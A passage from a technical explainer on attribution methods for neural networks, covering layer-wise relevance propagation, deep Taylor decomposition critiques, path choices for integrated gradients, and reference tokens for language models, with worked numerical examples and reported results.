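Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is older than deep Taylor decomposition, and Montavon and colleagues say its rules were originally chosen mainly by heuristics. These rules also correspond to particular roots. LRP-0 uses the direction $v_i = a_i$, which shrinks all inputs together. Without a bias, it reaches the origin, which is similar to using the shrunken copy $\varepsilon x$ of a whole input. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) implements LRP-γ with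 the direction $a_i(1 + \gamma)$ for inputs with positive weights and $a_i$ for the rest. Setting γ to zero gives LRP-0, and increasing γ brings the result closer to the z+ rule.

### From one neuron to a deep network

In a deep network, a neuron's relevance also depends on what the later layers do with its output. Montavon and colleagues approximate it as $R_j \approx c_j a_j$, where $c_j$ is a positive number that they treat as constant near the input. Because $c_j$ scales the neuron's slope and relevance equally, the root and the shares stay the same, and the rules above still apply. This approximation requires the z+ rule in every layer except the first, which can use the w² or the bounded-pixel rule.

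Montavon and colleagues first tested the method on pictures of two handwritten digits side by side. The network had to output 100 if one of them was a 0, 1, 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. For comparison, they searched for the nearest image that reduced the output to less than a tenth. These heatmaps missed parts of the digit, and the attributions fell well short of the output. The w² rule produced blurred, slightly misaligned heatmaps, while the bounded-pixel rule produced heatmaps that covered the whole digit. When they added a second layer to the network, the nearest-root heatmaps became noisy, but the layer-wise ones looked much the same.

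The method was also fast enough for CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, where Montavon and colleagues thought a root search would take too much computation. The heatmaps highlighted a shark's dorsal fin and the flame above some matches, but in an image of a scooter in a busy street, they spread much of the relevance over the background. The derivation requires biases to be zero or negative, but many neurons in these networks have positive ones. Montavon and colleagues treated each positive bias as an extra neuron that takes a share of the relevance, so that share never reaches the pixels.

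Montavon and colleagues judged the heatmaps by eye and measured only whether the attributions were non-negative and added up to the output. The rules guarantee both properties under the stated conditions. The researchers point out that a heatmap would also have both properties if it divided the output equally among the pixels or assigned all of it to the first pixel.

A clean heatmap also doesn't show that the root lacks the object. Suppose we apply the z+ rule to the earlier linear score with 150,528 weights of ±0.01 and an output of 5. If half the weights are positive and the average brightness is 0.5, the rule reaches a root by dimming the positively weighted values by about 1.3%, or at most three or four grey levels. This root looks almost identical to the photograph, as the nearest root does. The heatmap looks better only because the rule gives each positively weighted value credit in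 proportion to its brightness. If positive and negative weights are evenly mixed across the picture, the heatmap will resemble the photograph, whatever the score measures.

### Heatmaps that barely depend on the later layers

A more serious problem with the z+ rule in deep networks is that its heatmaps hardly depend on the later layers, even though the network uses those layers to distinguish between the classes. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) found this problem with many layer-wise rules.

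For example, suppose each layer has two neurons. The first passes 70% of its relevance to the first neuron in the layer below and 30% to the second, while the second passes on 40% and 60%. One layer down, the first neuron has 70% of the relevance if it all started at the first neuron, and 40% if it all started at the second. After five such layers, those shares are 57.2% and 57.0%, so where the relevance started has almost no effect on where it ends up.

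In matrix form, the relevance at the input is a product $Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n$ applied to the relevance at the output, and under the z+ rule no entry of these matrices is negative. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of this kind approaches a matrix of rank one, $C = c\,\gamma^\top$. For any starting relevance $r$,

$$C r = (\gamma^\top r)\, c$$

The pattern $c$ is always the same, and $r$ only changes its overall strength. Rescaling the heatmap for display removes even that difference.

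The theorem is about infinitely many layers, so Sixt and colleagues also measured the effect in a small CIFAR-10 network and two ImageNet networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using 200 images. They started with pairs of random relevance values at a given layer and checked how similar the results became further down. On both ImageNet networks, all the modified backpropagation methods they analysed converged towards a single pattern, except DeepLIFT and some LRP variants that give negative contributions a large weight, which produced noisy heatmaps. For one photograph, they used the z+ rule to explain VGG-16's scores for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". After they rescaled both heatmaps to run from 0 to 1, the absolute differences added up to 0.000371, so the heatmaps cannot help a user who asks "why cat rather than dog?"

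The type of layer matters as well as the number. Convolutional layers connect each neuron to a small patch of the layer below, so relevance from different parts of the picture mixes more slowly than in dense layers, where each neuron connects to the whole layer below. Negative contributions also help prevent convergence. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative contributions affect each other, and when Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged like the other methods. LRP-0 avoids convergence in ordinary ReLU networks because it is equivalent to gradient times input in those networks.

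### Sixt and Landgraf's critique

The 2020 paper showed that the z+ rule fails in this way, but it did not establish whether the underlying theory should have ruled it out. Sixt and Landgraf examine that theory and argue that it is too permissive.

Their first result limits where the roots may lie. Taylor's formula is exact in a ReLU network only if the root and the input belong to the same linear region, and applying the formula one layer at a time doesn't enlarge that region. A deep network can have a huge number of linear regions, many of them tiny, so a root that meets this condition may have to be very close to the input. Avoiding references that close was one reason for working layer by layer.

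The non-positive biases make the origin a root by guaranteeing that the network's output there is zero, but they don't solve this problem. With a bias of −1, for example, a neuron is off at the origin and has zero slope there, so the Taylor formula gives every input a contribution of zero. Any input that activates the neuron lies in a different linear region.

Suppose the roots do satisfy the condition. Sixt and Landgraf then distinguish two cases. If a small change in a layer's input leaves its root where it is, the whole procedure reduces to

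$$R(x) = R(\tilde x) + \nabla f(x) \odot (x - \tilde x)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors feature by feature. With a root at zero and no relevance there, this is gradient times input, so the layer-by-layer calculation adds nothing to a single gradient.

If the root moves with the input, its movement affects the explanation. In the one-neuron example, the z+ root is (1, 1) because the rule lowers the first activation until it equals the second. If the second activation rises from 1 to 1.1, the root moves to (1.1, 1.1), and the first activation's contribution falls from 1 to 0.9, although that activation hasn't changed. Under LRP-0, the root stays at the origin and the contribution stays at 2. The quantity to be explained at the next layer down therefore differs between the two rules. The theory doesn't restrict how the root moves, so Sixt and Landgraf conclude that a suitable choice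 can justify any explanation.

The example also shows how rough the approximation $R_j \approx c_j a_j$ can be. The first activation is 2 and its z+ contribution is 1, so $c$ is 0.5. When the second activation rises to 1.1, $c$ falls to 0.45, even though the method treats $c$ as constant.

Sixt and Landgraf then computed the roots explicitly in a small, untrained network with ten inputs, three layers of ten neurons, random weights and non-positive biases. For 1,000 random inputs with a network output above 0.1, they compared the gradient at each root with the gradient at the input. For LRP-γ with γ = 1, the gradients matched for only 38.70% of the roots, although the theory requires 100%. None of the rules they tested reached 100%. Equal gradients are necessary but not sufficient for two points to share a linear region, so the percentage of roots in the same region as the input could be even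 lower.

At 13.85% of the LRP-γ roots, the network's output was exactly the same as at the original input, so these roots are useless for explaining that output. Some of these cases may be harmless, because the root of a neuron with no relevance to pass on is the input itself.

One tiny, untrained network can't show how often this happens in practice. Sixt and Landgraf say they only needed a counterexample, and they expect deeper networks to do worse because such networks have more linear regions. Smooth activation functions would remove the boundaries between regions, but each layer would then add another order of derivatives to the calculation, and nobody knows how these terms behave.

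Choosing a baseline allows much the same freedom to justify any explanation as layer-wise methods do. But someone can look at a baseline and object that it is unrealistic. This is harder with the roots of a deep Taylor decomposition, which are scattered over thousands of neurons and usually never computed.

### Replies from users of LRP

One reply is to combine several rules. According to Sixt and Landgraf, a 2019 overview of LRP co-written by Montavon recommends LRP-0, LRP-γ and a numerically more stable version of LRP-0 for different layers. They report that it also recommends asking users which explanation they find easiest to understand. Kohlbrenner and colleagues (2020) used the z+ rule for convolutional layers and LRP-0 for dense ones, and found that the heatmaps did change with the class.

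Sixt and Landgraf accept that this is an improvement but consider it incomplete. The z+ rule still produces a nearly fixed pattern within the convolutional layers, and the dense layers can only strengthen or weaken regions of that pattern. If the last convolutional layer has 8 by 8 positions, the class can affect the heatmap only through an 8 by 8 grid. This may be enough to distinguish a cat on the left from a dog on the right, but not to show which details of the cat's face mattered.

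Arras and colleagues (2022) tested z+ heatmaps on a task with known answers, in which a network answered questions about pictures of simple objects, such as cubes and spheres. The heatmaps matched the objects in the questions well. Arras and colleagues suggested that the insensitivity to later layers might mainly affect networks with very many layers.

Sixt and Landgraf trained the same type of network, which answered 93.47% of the questions correctly, and compared 1,000 heatmaps. The heatmaps looked the same whether they explained the correct answer or a wrong one, but they highlighted different regions when the question changed. The network combines the question with the image features before its later layers, so the question affects the activations that the z+ rule uses. The heatmap can therefore highlight the right object without showing why the network gave its answer. Retraining only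 the final layers to answer "sphere" instead of "cube" would not change the heatmap.

Both results can be true, because the z+ rule can locate the relevant object well without explaining the choice between answers. Researchers have used LRP and related methods to classify whale sounds, study climate data and look for signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. A z+ heatmap may help a radiologist decide which region to inspect, but it can't show why the network chose one diagnosis over another unless it changes with the diagnosis.

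In transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, attention layers multiply activations by weights that the network computes from other activations. Sixt and Landgraf note that the higher-order terms, which vanish in ReLU networks, don't vanish in transformers. For example, the Taylor decomposition of the earlier function $x_1 x_2$ at (0, 0) gives both features zero. If we instead treat $x_1$ as a constant weight, $x_2$ gets the full output of 1 and the total is correct, but $x_1$ gets nothing, so the explanation leaves out why that weight was large. Ali and colleagues (2022) extended LRP to transformers with rules meant to preserve the total. This is useful, but as with the other rules, preserving the total doesn't show that it is divided correctly among the features.

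### Whether the roots correspond to a real input

Even if each neuron's root is reasonable by itself, the roots may not all correspond to the same picture. In Montavon and colleagues' first digit network, each of the 400 hidden neurons can have a different altered copy of the picture as its root. In higher layers, a root is a list of activations, and there may be no picture that produces it.

A network with two input pixels, $p$ and $q$, shows what can go wrong. Its hidden neurons compute $a_1 = p + q$ and $a_2 = q$, and its output is $a_1 - a_2$. For non-negative pixel values, the output equals $p$, so $q$ has no effect. If both pixels are 1, the hidden activations are (2, 1) and the output is 1, as in the one-neuron example.

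| Rule in the upper layer | Relevance of $a_1$ and $a_2$ | Attribution of $p$ | Attribution of $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 2 and −1 | 1 | 0 |
| LRP-γ with γ = 1 | 4/3 and −1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| z+ | 1 and 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Here $a_1$ divides its relevance equally between the two pixels, as all of the rules above prescribe for pixel values between 0 and 1. The neuron $a_2$ passes all of its relevance to $q$. The z+ rule gives half the credit to a pixel that does not affect the network's output, while IG gives that pixel zero for any baseline with values between 0 and 1.

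The z+ root in the upper layer is a good one. Its activations, (1, 1), correspond to the picture with $p = 0$ and $q = 1$, which differs from the input only in the pixel that matters. The mistake is in the layer below, where the root of $a_1$ sets both pixels to zero. The explanation therefore compares the input with a different picture in each layer, and $q$ gets credit because of this mismatch. With LRP-0, both layers use the all-zero picture, so the contributions of $q$ cancel. The w² root for the output neuron, (1.5, 1.5), would require $q = 1.5$, which isn't a valid pixel value.

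LRP-0 is therefore the easiest of these rules to interpret as a comparison with one input, at least in networks without biases. But that input is all zeros, so it has the weaknesses of any black or mean-colour reference, and the attributions can be as noisy as the gradient. The other rules give smoother heatmaps partly because their references at different layers don't have to match a single image. As a result, a user of the z+ rule, for example, can't show which input the prediction was compared with.

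DeepLIFT avoids the mismatch by computing every neuron's reference value from the same reference picture. In the two-pixel network, with $p = 0$ and $q = 1$ as the reference, $a_1$ differs from its reference value by 1 and $a_2$ doesn't differ at all. The whole difference in $a_1$ comes from $p$, so $p$ gets an attribution of 1 and $q$ gets 0. The reference values inside the network always correspond to a real input, but the user has to choose that input first.

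## Checking the path from the reference to the input

A reference can meet every requirement and still produce a misleading explanation. IG adds up gradients along the straight line from the reference to the input, and that line can pass through unrealistic inputs even when both ends are realistic. For example, the midpoint between two photographs looks like a double exposure.

To see how much this can matter, suppose all the data lie on the unit circle and the network computes

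$$f(x) = x_1 + 3\,(x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 1)^2$$

The bracket is zero on the circle, so $f = x_1$ for all real data. The input is (1, 0), with an output of 1. The point (0, 1) seems an excellent reference, since its output is 0, it lies on the data, and no other root on the data is closer to the input. After a fraction $t$ of the straight path, the point is $(t, 1-t)$ and the bracket equals $-2t(1-t)$. IG therefore gives

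$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = \int_0^1 \big(1 - 24t^2(1-t)\big)\,dt = -1, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = \int_0^1 24t(1-t)^2\,dt = 2$$

On real data the output is simply $x_1$, yet $x_1$ gets a negative attribution and $x_2$ gets twice the entire output.

IG also works with a curved path $\gamma(t)$ if we multiply each gradient by the change in the feature at that point of the path:

$$A_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{dt}\,dt$$

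Along the arc of the circle from (0, 1) to (1, 0), the gradient is always (1, 0), so the attributions are 1 and 0. Both paths give attributions that sum to 1, so checking completeness can't reveal the problem. Checking the output along the path does, because halfway along the straight line the output is 1.25, although no real input has an output above 1.

The 3 in the formula doesn't affect any prediction on real data, but replacing it with 300 changes the straight-path attributions to −199 and 200. Straight paths are safer when the data follow linear rules, such as the one linking income and tax in the loan example.

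### Adversarial examples along the path

In *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues attribute part of the noise in IG heatmaps to the straight path. They blame adversarial examples along the path in one version of the abstract, but refer to accumulated noise in the conference paper. They describe points on the path where some very close neighbours have very high scores and others very low ones, so the gradients there are steep.

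For one photograph, the score hardly changed over the last 70% of the path, but the gradients stayed large. Their effects on the score cancelled out, but individual pixels still received large positive and negative attributions. This noise may not average out along the path, since Kapishnikov and colleagues found that gradients at different points tend to be correlated.

Their method, Guided IG, changes the pixels in a different order:

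1. Start at the reference and compute the gradient.
2. Among the features that haven't reached their input values, select the 10% with the smallest absolute gradients.
3. Move only these features towards their input values, and add each one's gradient times its change to its attribution.
4. Repeat until every feature matches the input.

The features to which the network is most sensitive therefore wait until their gradients shrink or no others remain. (Sarpong and Commey describe the selection rule the wrong way round, with the steepest features moving first.)

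In the circle example, moving one feature at a time in tiny steps keeps Guided IG within about 5% of the circle, because the gradients grow as the path moves inwards. The attributions are about 0.62 and 0.38, much better than −1 and 2. But if we swap the input and the reference, Guided IG first raises $x_2$ from 0 to 1 and only then lowers $x_1$. The path passes through (1, 1), far outside the circle, and the attributions are −4 and 3. The rule uses only the gradients at the current point, so it doesn't account for where the path will lead. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024) warn in *Manifold Integrated Gradients* that Guided IG can stray into regions associated with adversarial examples.

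Kapishnikov and colleagues limit such detours by making the path pass through anchors, which are points on the straight line. The table shows how well each heatmap agreed with human annotations, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All methods that need a reference used a black image.

| Method | ImageNet (Inception) | Open Images | Retina scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
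| IG | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| BlurIG | 0.662 | 0.619 | 0.830 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |

Without anchors, Guided IG did best on both sets of ordinary photographs but worse than an edge detector on the retina scans. With 20 anchors, it did better than IG on all three datasets. Kapishnikov and colleagues suggest 20 as a reasonable default, but the retina results show that users should test that number on their own data.

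They also tested closed paths, which go from an image through two random points and back. They argue that every pixel's correct attribution is zero when averaged over all closed paths, because each path and its reverse cancel out. On three networks, Guided IG's squared error was between 3.6 and 5.2 times smaller than IG's. This suggests that Guided IG is less noisy, but a method that always returned zeros would get a perfect score on this test.

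### Paths through blurred images

Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, start from a heavily blurred copy of the input and gradually sharpen it. If $x^{(s)}$ is the image at blur strength $s$, their method, BlurIG, computes

$$\mathrm{BlurIG}_i(x) = \int_{\infty}^{0} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x^{(s)}\big)\,\frac{\partial x_i^{(s)}}{\partial s}\,ds$$

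In practice, the method blurs the image at a series of strengths. At each strength, it multiplies each pixel's gradient by the change in that pixel, then it adds up the results. The user doesn't supply a separate reference but must choose a maximum blur strong enough to remove the relevant information.

The argument for this path is that blurring shouldn't add features to the picture. As the blur increases, local brightness peaks can't get brighter and local lows can't get darker. Xu and colleagues cite a theorem that Gaussian blur is the only smoothing filter with this property that also treats directions and scales consistently. Fading from random noise can create new peaks, and the network may respond to something the photograph doesn't contain. But the theorem only covers brightness, so a blurred picture can still resemble another class or be unlike anything in the training data.

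Xu and colleagues therefore checked the last wrong class the network predicted along each path before it predicted the correct one. For lemons, this was most often "ping-pong ball" along the blur path and "jackfruit" along IG's. For the junco, a small bird, it was most often "stingray" along IG's path. Across 100 classes with 50 images each, they measured how far these labels were from the correct ones in a hierarchy of concepts. The average distance was 8.59 for BlurIG and 9.17 for IG from random noise. The difference was small and only narrowly passed their significance test, and most of the intermediate labels on both paths were still quite unrelated to the object.

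BlurIG also shows at which level of detail the network recognises an object. Evidence for a steel arch bridge accumulated mostly at medium blur, while evidence for a Maltese dog appeared only when the picture was almost sharp. For a carton of eggnog, BlurIG highlighted the label, while IG highlighted the top of the carton. The network classified similar containers without the label as "water jug", which supports BlurIG's explanation.

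BlurIG has a bias towards shape. For a baboon, it highlighted the head and limbs, while IG with a greyscale copy as its reference highlighted the pink face. On ImageNet, BlurIG's agreement with boxes around the object was 0.738, compared with 0.710 for IG from black and 0.729 for IG averaged over black and white references. On retina scans, BlurIG and IG from black were almost equal, at 0.831 and 0.828. Martino and Tschiatschek found much larger advantages for BlurIG, but their tests also used blurring, to remove pixels.

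### Geodesics from a generative model

A geodesic is a shortest path on a curved surface. Manifold integrated gradients, developed by the group that later proposed PCG, looks for a short path through images that a generative model can produce. The model is a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses each image into a code and reconstructs it. The method works as follows:

1. Find the codes of the reference and the input, and place points $z_0, \dots, z_T$ on the straight line between them.
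2. Keep the two ends fixed and adjust the other codes by gradient descent, for up to 300 rounds, to minimise
$$E = \frac{T}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1} \|g(z_{i+1}) - g(z_i)\|^2$$
where $g(z)$ is the image produced from the code $z$.
3. Add up the classifier's gradients times the pixel changes along the resulting series of images.

A small $E$ means the images change in short, even steps. For the circle, an ideal generator would turn an angle into a point on the circle, and this procedure would find the arc and give attributions of 1 and 0.

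The experiments used photographs of pets and flowers. The table shows sensitivity and infidelity, and lower is better for both. Sensitivity is the largest change in the heatmap after a small change to the input. Infidelity measures how badly the attributions predict the effect of changing pixels.

| Measure | IG | BlurIG | IG averaged over noisy copies | Manifold integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
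| Sensitivity, pets | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Sensitivity, flowers | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Infidelity, pets | 7.65 | 6.41 | 4.30 | 1.86 |
| Infidelity, flowers | 15.26 | 12.19 | 9.81 | 3.46 |

Zaher and colleagues also attacked the explanations by altering photographs slightly so that IG's heatmap resembled another picture's while the predicted class stayed the same. With a VGG-16 classifier on the pet photographs, the similarity between the heatmaps before and after the attack was 0.43 for IG and 0.87 for manifold integrated gradients, where 1 means identical. However, the attack targeted IG, and Zaher and colleagues acknowledge that new attacks could target their own method.

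These are large improvements, but Zaher and colleagues trained the classifiers on the VAE's reconstructions of the photographs, so the classifiers had already learned from the kind of image that appears along the path. Someone who wants to explain an existing network would have to retrain it, and would then be explaining a different network. The references were solid black and solid white images, which the VAE could reproduce cleanly only because Zaher and colleagues added such images to its training data. They are still not realistic photographs, even though the VAE can generate them.

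A path can also stay near the data without a generative model. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) uses paths through genetic data from real people. It notes that a straight line passes through genotypes nobody has observed, and that rounding each variant to a valid value doesn't solve this because the combination may still never occur.

### Geodesics from the network's own gradients

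In *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, Salek and Enguehard (2025) derive distances from the network being explained, so they need no generator. They call their method Geodesic IG and present two algorithms for finding its path.

The first method suits data with few features. It connects each sampled point to its nearest neighbours and gives each connection a weight, which is the distance between the points times the average length of the gradient between them. A standard shortest-path algorithm then finds the path from the reference to the input with the lowest total weight. In the circle example, the arc has a weight of about 1.6 and the straight line about 3.7, so the algorithm finds a route near the arc. This happens because the network's output changes steeply off the circle. If it were flat there, nothing would keep the path near the data.

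The second algorithm, for images, starts with the straight line and adjusts the points on it, penalising both their distance from the line and the length of the gradient at each point. The printed formula subtracts the gradient term, which would reward steep regions, so an implementation should follow the written description and add the term.

Salek and Enguehard tested the methods on a two-dimensional dataset of interlocking half-moons. They ranked points by the sum of their absolute attributions and measured the share of the top half that the network assigned to the class being explained. Averaged over noise levels, this share was about 88% for the first algorithm, 84% for the second, 81% for IG and 60% for Guided IG. The test favours methods whose attributions don't cancel, because a point with large positive and negative attributions ranks highly even if the network's output for it is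 low.

They also explained a ConvNeXt network's predictions for 100 photographs, using a black reference. Hiding the pixels that Geodesic IG ranked highest reduced the predicted probability more than hiding those that IG ranked highest, with summary scores of 0.27 and 0.21. A random ranking scored 0.16. Geodesic IG took about 840 seconds per image, and IG took about one second. A later, independent comparison by Martino and Tschiatschek also favored Geodesic IG over IG. On ResNet-18, its deletion score of 0.135 was better than IG's but worse than BlurIG's.

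The theory is less convincing. Salek and Enguehard want the absolute attributions to add up to the absolute difference in output, so that positive and negative credit never cancel. They claim to prove that a path has this property exactly when it is a geodesic. But for $f = x_1 - x_2$, with (0, 0) as the reference and (2, 1) as the input, every path gives attributions of 2 and −1. Their absolute values add up to 3, while the output differs by only 1, so even a geodesic lacks the property. The property is also not always desirable, since the −1 correctly shows that $x_2$ lowered the output.

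The formal definition of length also differs from the cost in the first algorithm. It counts only how much the output rises and falls along the path. If the output is higher at the input than at the reference, every path along which the output never falls is therefore a shortest path. In the circle example, the arc and the path that Guided IG takes from (0, 1) are both shortest paths but give different attributions, so the definition doesn't determine a single explanation.

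### Properties that a curved path can lose

All these methods satisfy completeness for the endpoints they use, and assign zero attribution to a feature that does not affect the network's output. For manifold integrated gradients, the endpoints are reconstructions of the reference and the input. Other properties depend on how the method selects its path.

| Method | Path depends on the network? | Linearity | Credit for a feature with the same value at both ends |
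|---|---|---|---|
| IG | No | Kept | Never |
| BlurIG | No | Kept | Possible |
| Manifold integrated gradients | No | Kept | Possible |
| Guided IG | Yes | Lost | Never |
| Geodesic IG | Yes | Lost | Possible |

**Linearity** means that the attributions for a sum of two functions equal the sums of their attributions. Guided IG violates this on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). It gives $x_1x_2 + 2x_1$ attributions of (3, 0) and $2x_1$ attributions of (2, 0), so linearity requires (1, 0) for $x_1x_2$. But the two gradients of $x_1x_2$ stay equal along its path, so both features move together and the attributions are (1/2, 1/2). FRInGe's path also depends on the network, so it can violate linearity too.

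**Symmetry** means that two features get equal credit if they have equal values and the function treats them identically. Among path methods, only IG guarantees this for every function. Kapishnikov and colleagues argue that Guided IG still satisfies symmetry for any given function, while Sarpong and Commey say that it loses the property. Guided IG gives the two features equal credit when they tie exactly, as in $x_1x_2$. But moving the reference from (0, 0) to (0, 0.01) gives all the credit to $x_1$, and moving it to (0.01, 0) gives it all to $x_2$. IG's attributions stay close to (1/2, 1/2) in both cases. Xu and colleagues reject symmetry for images because it ignores where the pixels are.

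**Credit for unchanged features** can be an advantage. Salek and Enguehard show a photograph of black jets, and IG with a black reference gives the jets almost no credit. On a curved path, a black pixel can become brighter and then darker again, and so receive credit. This makes the explanation harder to describe, because the credit comes from the detour rather than from a difference between the two images. The formula they print for the first algorithm would still give such pixels zero credit, because it multiplies by the total difference between input and reference. It should use the change over each segment of the path.

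### Repairing only the path or only the reference

Changing the path can't fix a bad reference for a linear function, because the gradient is the same everywhere. For $f = x_1 + 10x_2$ at (1, 0), $x_2$ gets about 99% of the attribution when the reference is the nearest root, whether the path is straight, curved or guided. In a nonlinear network, a better path can remove noise, but the attributions still explain only the difference in output between the input and the reference. On the circle, a reference at (0.71, 0.71) already has an output of about 0.71, so even attributions along the arc explain only 0.29 of the output of 1.

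Changing only the reference does not fix the problem in the first example, where a realistic, neutral reference gave attributions of −1 and 2. Newer methods try to combine several improvements. For example, according to *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), Manifold-Aligned Guided IG selects features as Guided IG does but keeps the path close to the data.

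Even a good reference and a path that never leaves the data don't guarantee a unique answer. Remove the square from the first example, so that

$$f(x) = x_1 + 3\,(x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 1)$$

This network also computes $x_1$ for all real data. But its gradient on the circle has a large component pointing away from the circle, and every path from (0, 1) to (1, 0), including the arc, gives attributions of 4 and −3.

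The projection proposed by Anders and colleagues removes that component. Along the arc, it gives attributions of 2/3 to $x_1$ and 1/3 to $x_2$ for both networks, and for any other smooth function that equals $x_1$ on the circle. The explanation no longer depends on behaviour that the data do not determine, but $x_2$ now gets 1/3 even if the network computes exactly $x_1$ everywhere. Projecting the gradients therefore suits a user who cares only about the network's behaviour on real data, but not one who needs to know which features the network uses.

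## Choosing a reference for text and language models

A word can't be changed by a small amount the way a pixel's brightness can. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one by a list of numbers called an embedding. The base version of BERT, a widely used language model, has about 30,000 tokens, each with an embedding of 768 numbers. These embeddings are isolated points in a 768-dimensional space, and almost all other points in that space correspond to no token.

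To use IG on text, we choose a reference embedding for each token and add up the attributions of the 768 numbers in the token's embedding to get one attribution per token. As with images, the reference can be outside the data distribution. Points along the path can be too, because the point halfway between the embedding of "good" and the reference is usually not the embedding of any word.

Deleting the word instead avoids artificial embeddings but often leaves an unnatural sentence. If "the movie was good" becomes "the movie was", the output changes both because "good" is missing and because the sentence is incomplete.

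### Reference tokens and training data

*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes four common references for RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. Whether a model has learned to handle these references depends on how it was trained. BERT is trained to predict hidden words, GPT-style models to predict the next token, and masked diffusion models to restore texts in which a random share of the tokens is hidden.

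| Reference | BERT-style models | GPT-style models | Masked diffusion models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | Not a word | Not a word | Not a word |
| Padding token | Filler, normally ignored | Filler, if used at all | Filler, if used at all |
| Mask token | In the training data | Usually absent | In the training data |
| Average embedding | Not a word | Not a word | Not a word |

The padding token brings short texts up to a common length. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argues that the token's embedding is untrained and so could lie close to some words and far from others. The mask token seems a better choice because BERT was trained to treat it as a hidden word. GPT-2 has no mask token, so Enguehard suggests using the padding token for that model.

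Even for BERT, a sentence made entirely of mask tokens is unusual, since its original training hid only about 15% of the tokens. Later training to classify reviews may not include any masks. The output for a fully masked sentence also isn't guaranteed to be neutral. The RoBERTa paper therefore calls for a reference output close to zero. It also keeps the tokens that mark the start and end of the text unchanged, so they get no attribution.

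Another solution is to train the model on the reference. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) do this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* with Steerling-8B, a masked diffusion model. They argue that using zeros, random tokens or arbitrary masks as the reference usually shows how a model extrapolates rather than what a token contributes. They train Steerling-8B with anywhere from none to all of the tokens masked, so it learns to handle missing information. They then measure a token's importance by how much the output score changes when they replace that token with a mask.

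This makes the reference familiar to the model, but the surrounding words can still reveal the original word. If the mask replaces "Tower" in "the Eiffel Tower", the model can easily infer the missing word, so "Tower" may get little credit. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Their approach is most useful to someone building a new model, since an existing one would need further training.

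### Moving through real words

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, keep the padding token as the reference but replace the straight path with one that stays closer to real words. Their method, discretized integrated gradients (DIG), works as follows:

1. Start at the embedding of the input word and look up its nearest neighbours in the vocabulary.
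2. Choose one neighbour as an anchor. One version picks the neighbour that needs the smallest adjustment in step 3, and another picks the one with the most coordinates that need no adjustment.
3. Adjust any coordinate of the anchor that doesn't lie between the input word and the reference.
4. Use the adjusted point as the next point on the path, and repeat from the anchor.
5. Add up the gradients times the changes along the path.

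For example, suppose the input word is at (4, 4), the reference at (0, 0) and the anchor at (3, 5). The first coordinate can stay at 3, but the second is 5, which lies outside the range from 0 to 4. The method replaces the 5 with a value one step from the input word towards the reference, which is 3 if the path has four steps. The path goes through (3, 3), which is near the anchor but isn't a word.

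Sanyal and Ren tested DIG on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), using three datasets of film reviews. The log-odds score is the change in the log-probability of the predicted class when padding replaces the 20% of words ranked most important, and a more negative score is better. DIG had the best score in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. For DistilBERT on the SST2 dataset, switching from IG to DIG improved the score from −0.950 to −1.259 and reduced the average distance from the path to the nearest word from 0.344 to 0.227. People also ranked DIG's explanations higher than IG's in a study with 50 sentences from each of two datasets.

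The evidence that closeness to words caused the improvement is weaker. The correlation between the distance and the log-odds score averaged only 0.32. For DistilBERT on IMDB, a set of longer reviews, IG scored −0.446 and the best version of DIG scored −0.878. Choosing anchors at random from the whole vocabulary scored −0.834, so most of the improvement there did not require a careful search for anchors.

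### Changing one word at a time

Enguehard points out that DIG still changes every word at once. Each point may be near a word, but together the words can form a sentence with a different meaning. Sequential integrated gradients (SIG) instead explains each word separately:

1. Replace one word with the mask token and leave the others unchanged.
2. Apply IG along the straight line from this sentence to the original one.
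3. Add up the attributions of the word's coordinates.
4. Repeat for every word, then divide all the results by a common factor.

Let $\bar{x}^i$ be the sentence with word $i$ masked. By completeness, the coordinates of that word add up to

$$\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x) = F(x) - F(\bar{x}^i)$$

This is just the change in output when the mask replaces the word, the same kind of comparison that Madsen and colleagues use. If only the word totals matter, we don't need gradients or a path. A 25-word sentence then requires 26 runs of the model, whereas SIG with 10 steps requires 250 gradient calculations.

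The totals don't add up to the difference in score between the original sentence and a fully masked one. Suppose a sentiment model gives "not bad" a score of 1, which falls to −2 when we mask "not" and to −0.5 when we mask "bad". Before step 4, the two words get 3 and 1.5, which add up to 4.5. If the fully masked sentence scores 0, the difference to explain is 1. SIG can also give words too little credit. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", and either word is enough for the highest score, masking one of them doesn't change the score, so both get zero.

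Enguehard used the same models and datasets as Sanyal and Ren, with both padding and mask tokens as references. The table shows the results for DistilBERT on SST2. Comprehensiveness measures how much removing the top-ranked words changes the predicted probability, and higher is better.

| Method | Log-odds, padding | Log-odds, mask | Comprehensiveness, padding | Comprehensiveness, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
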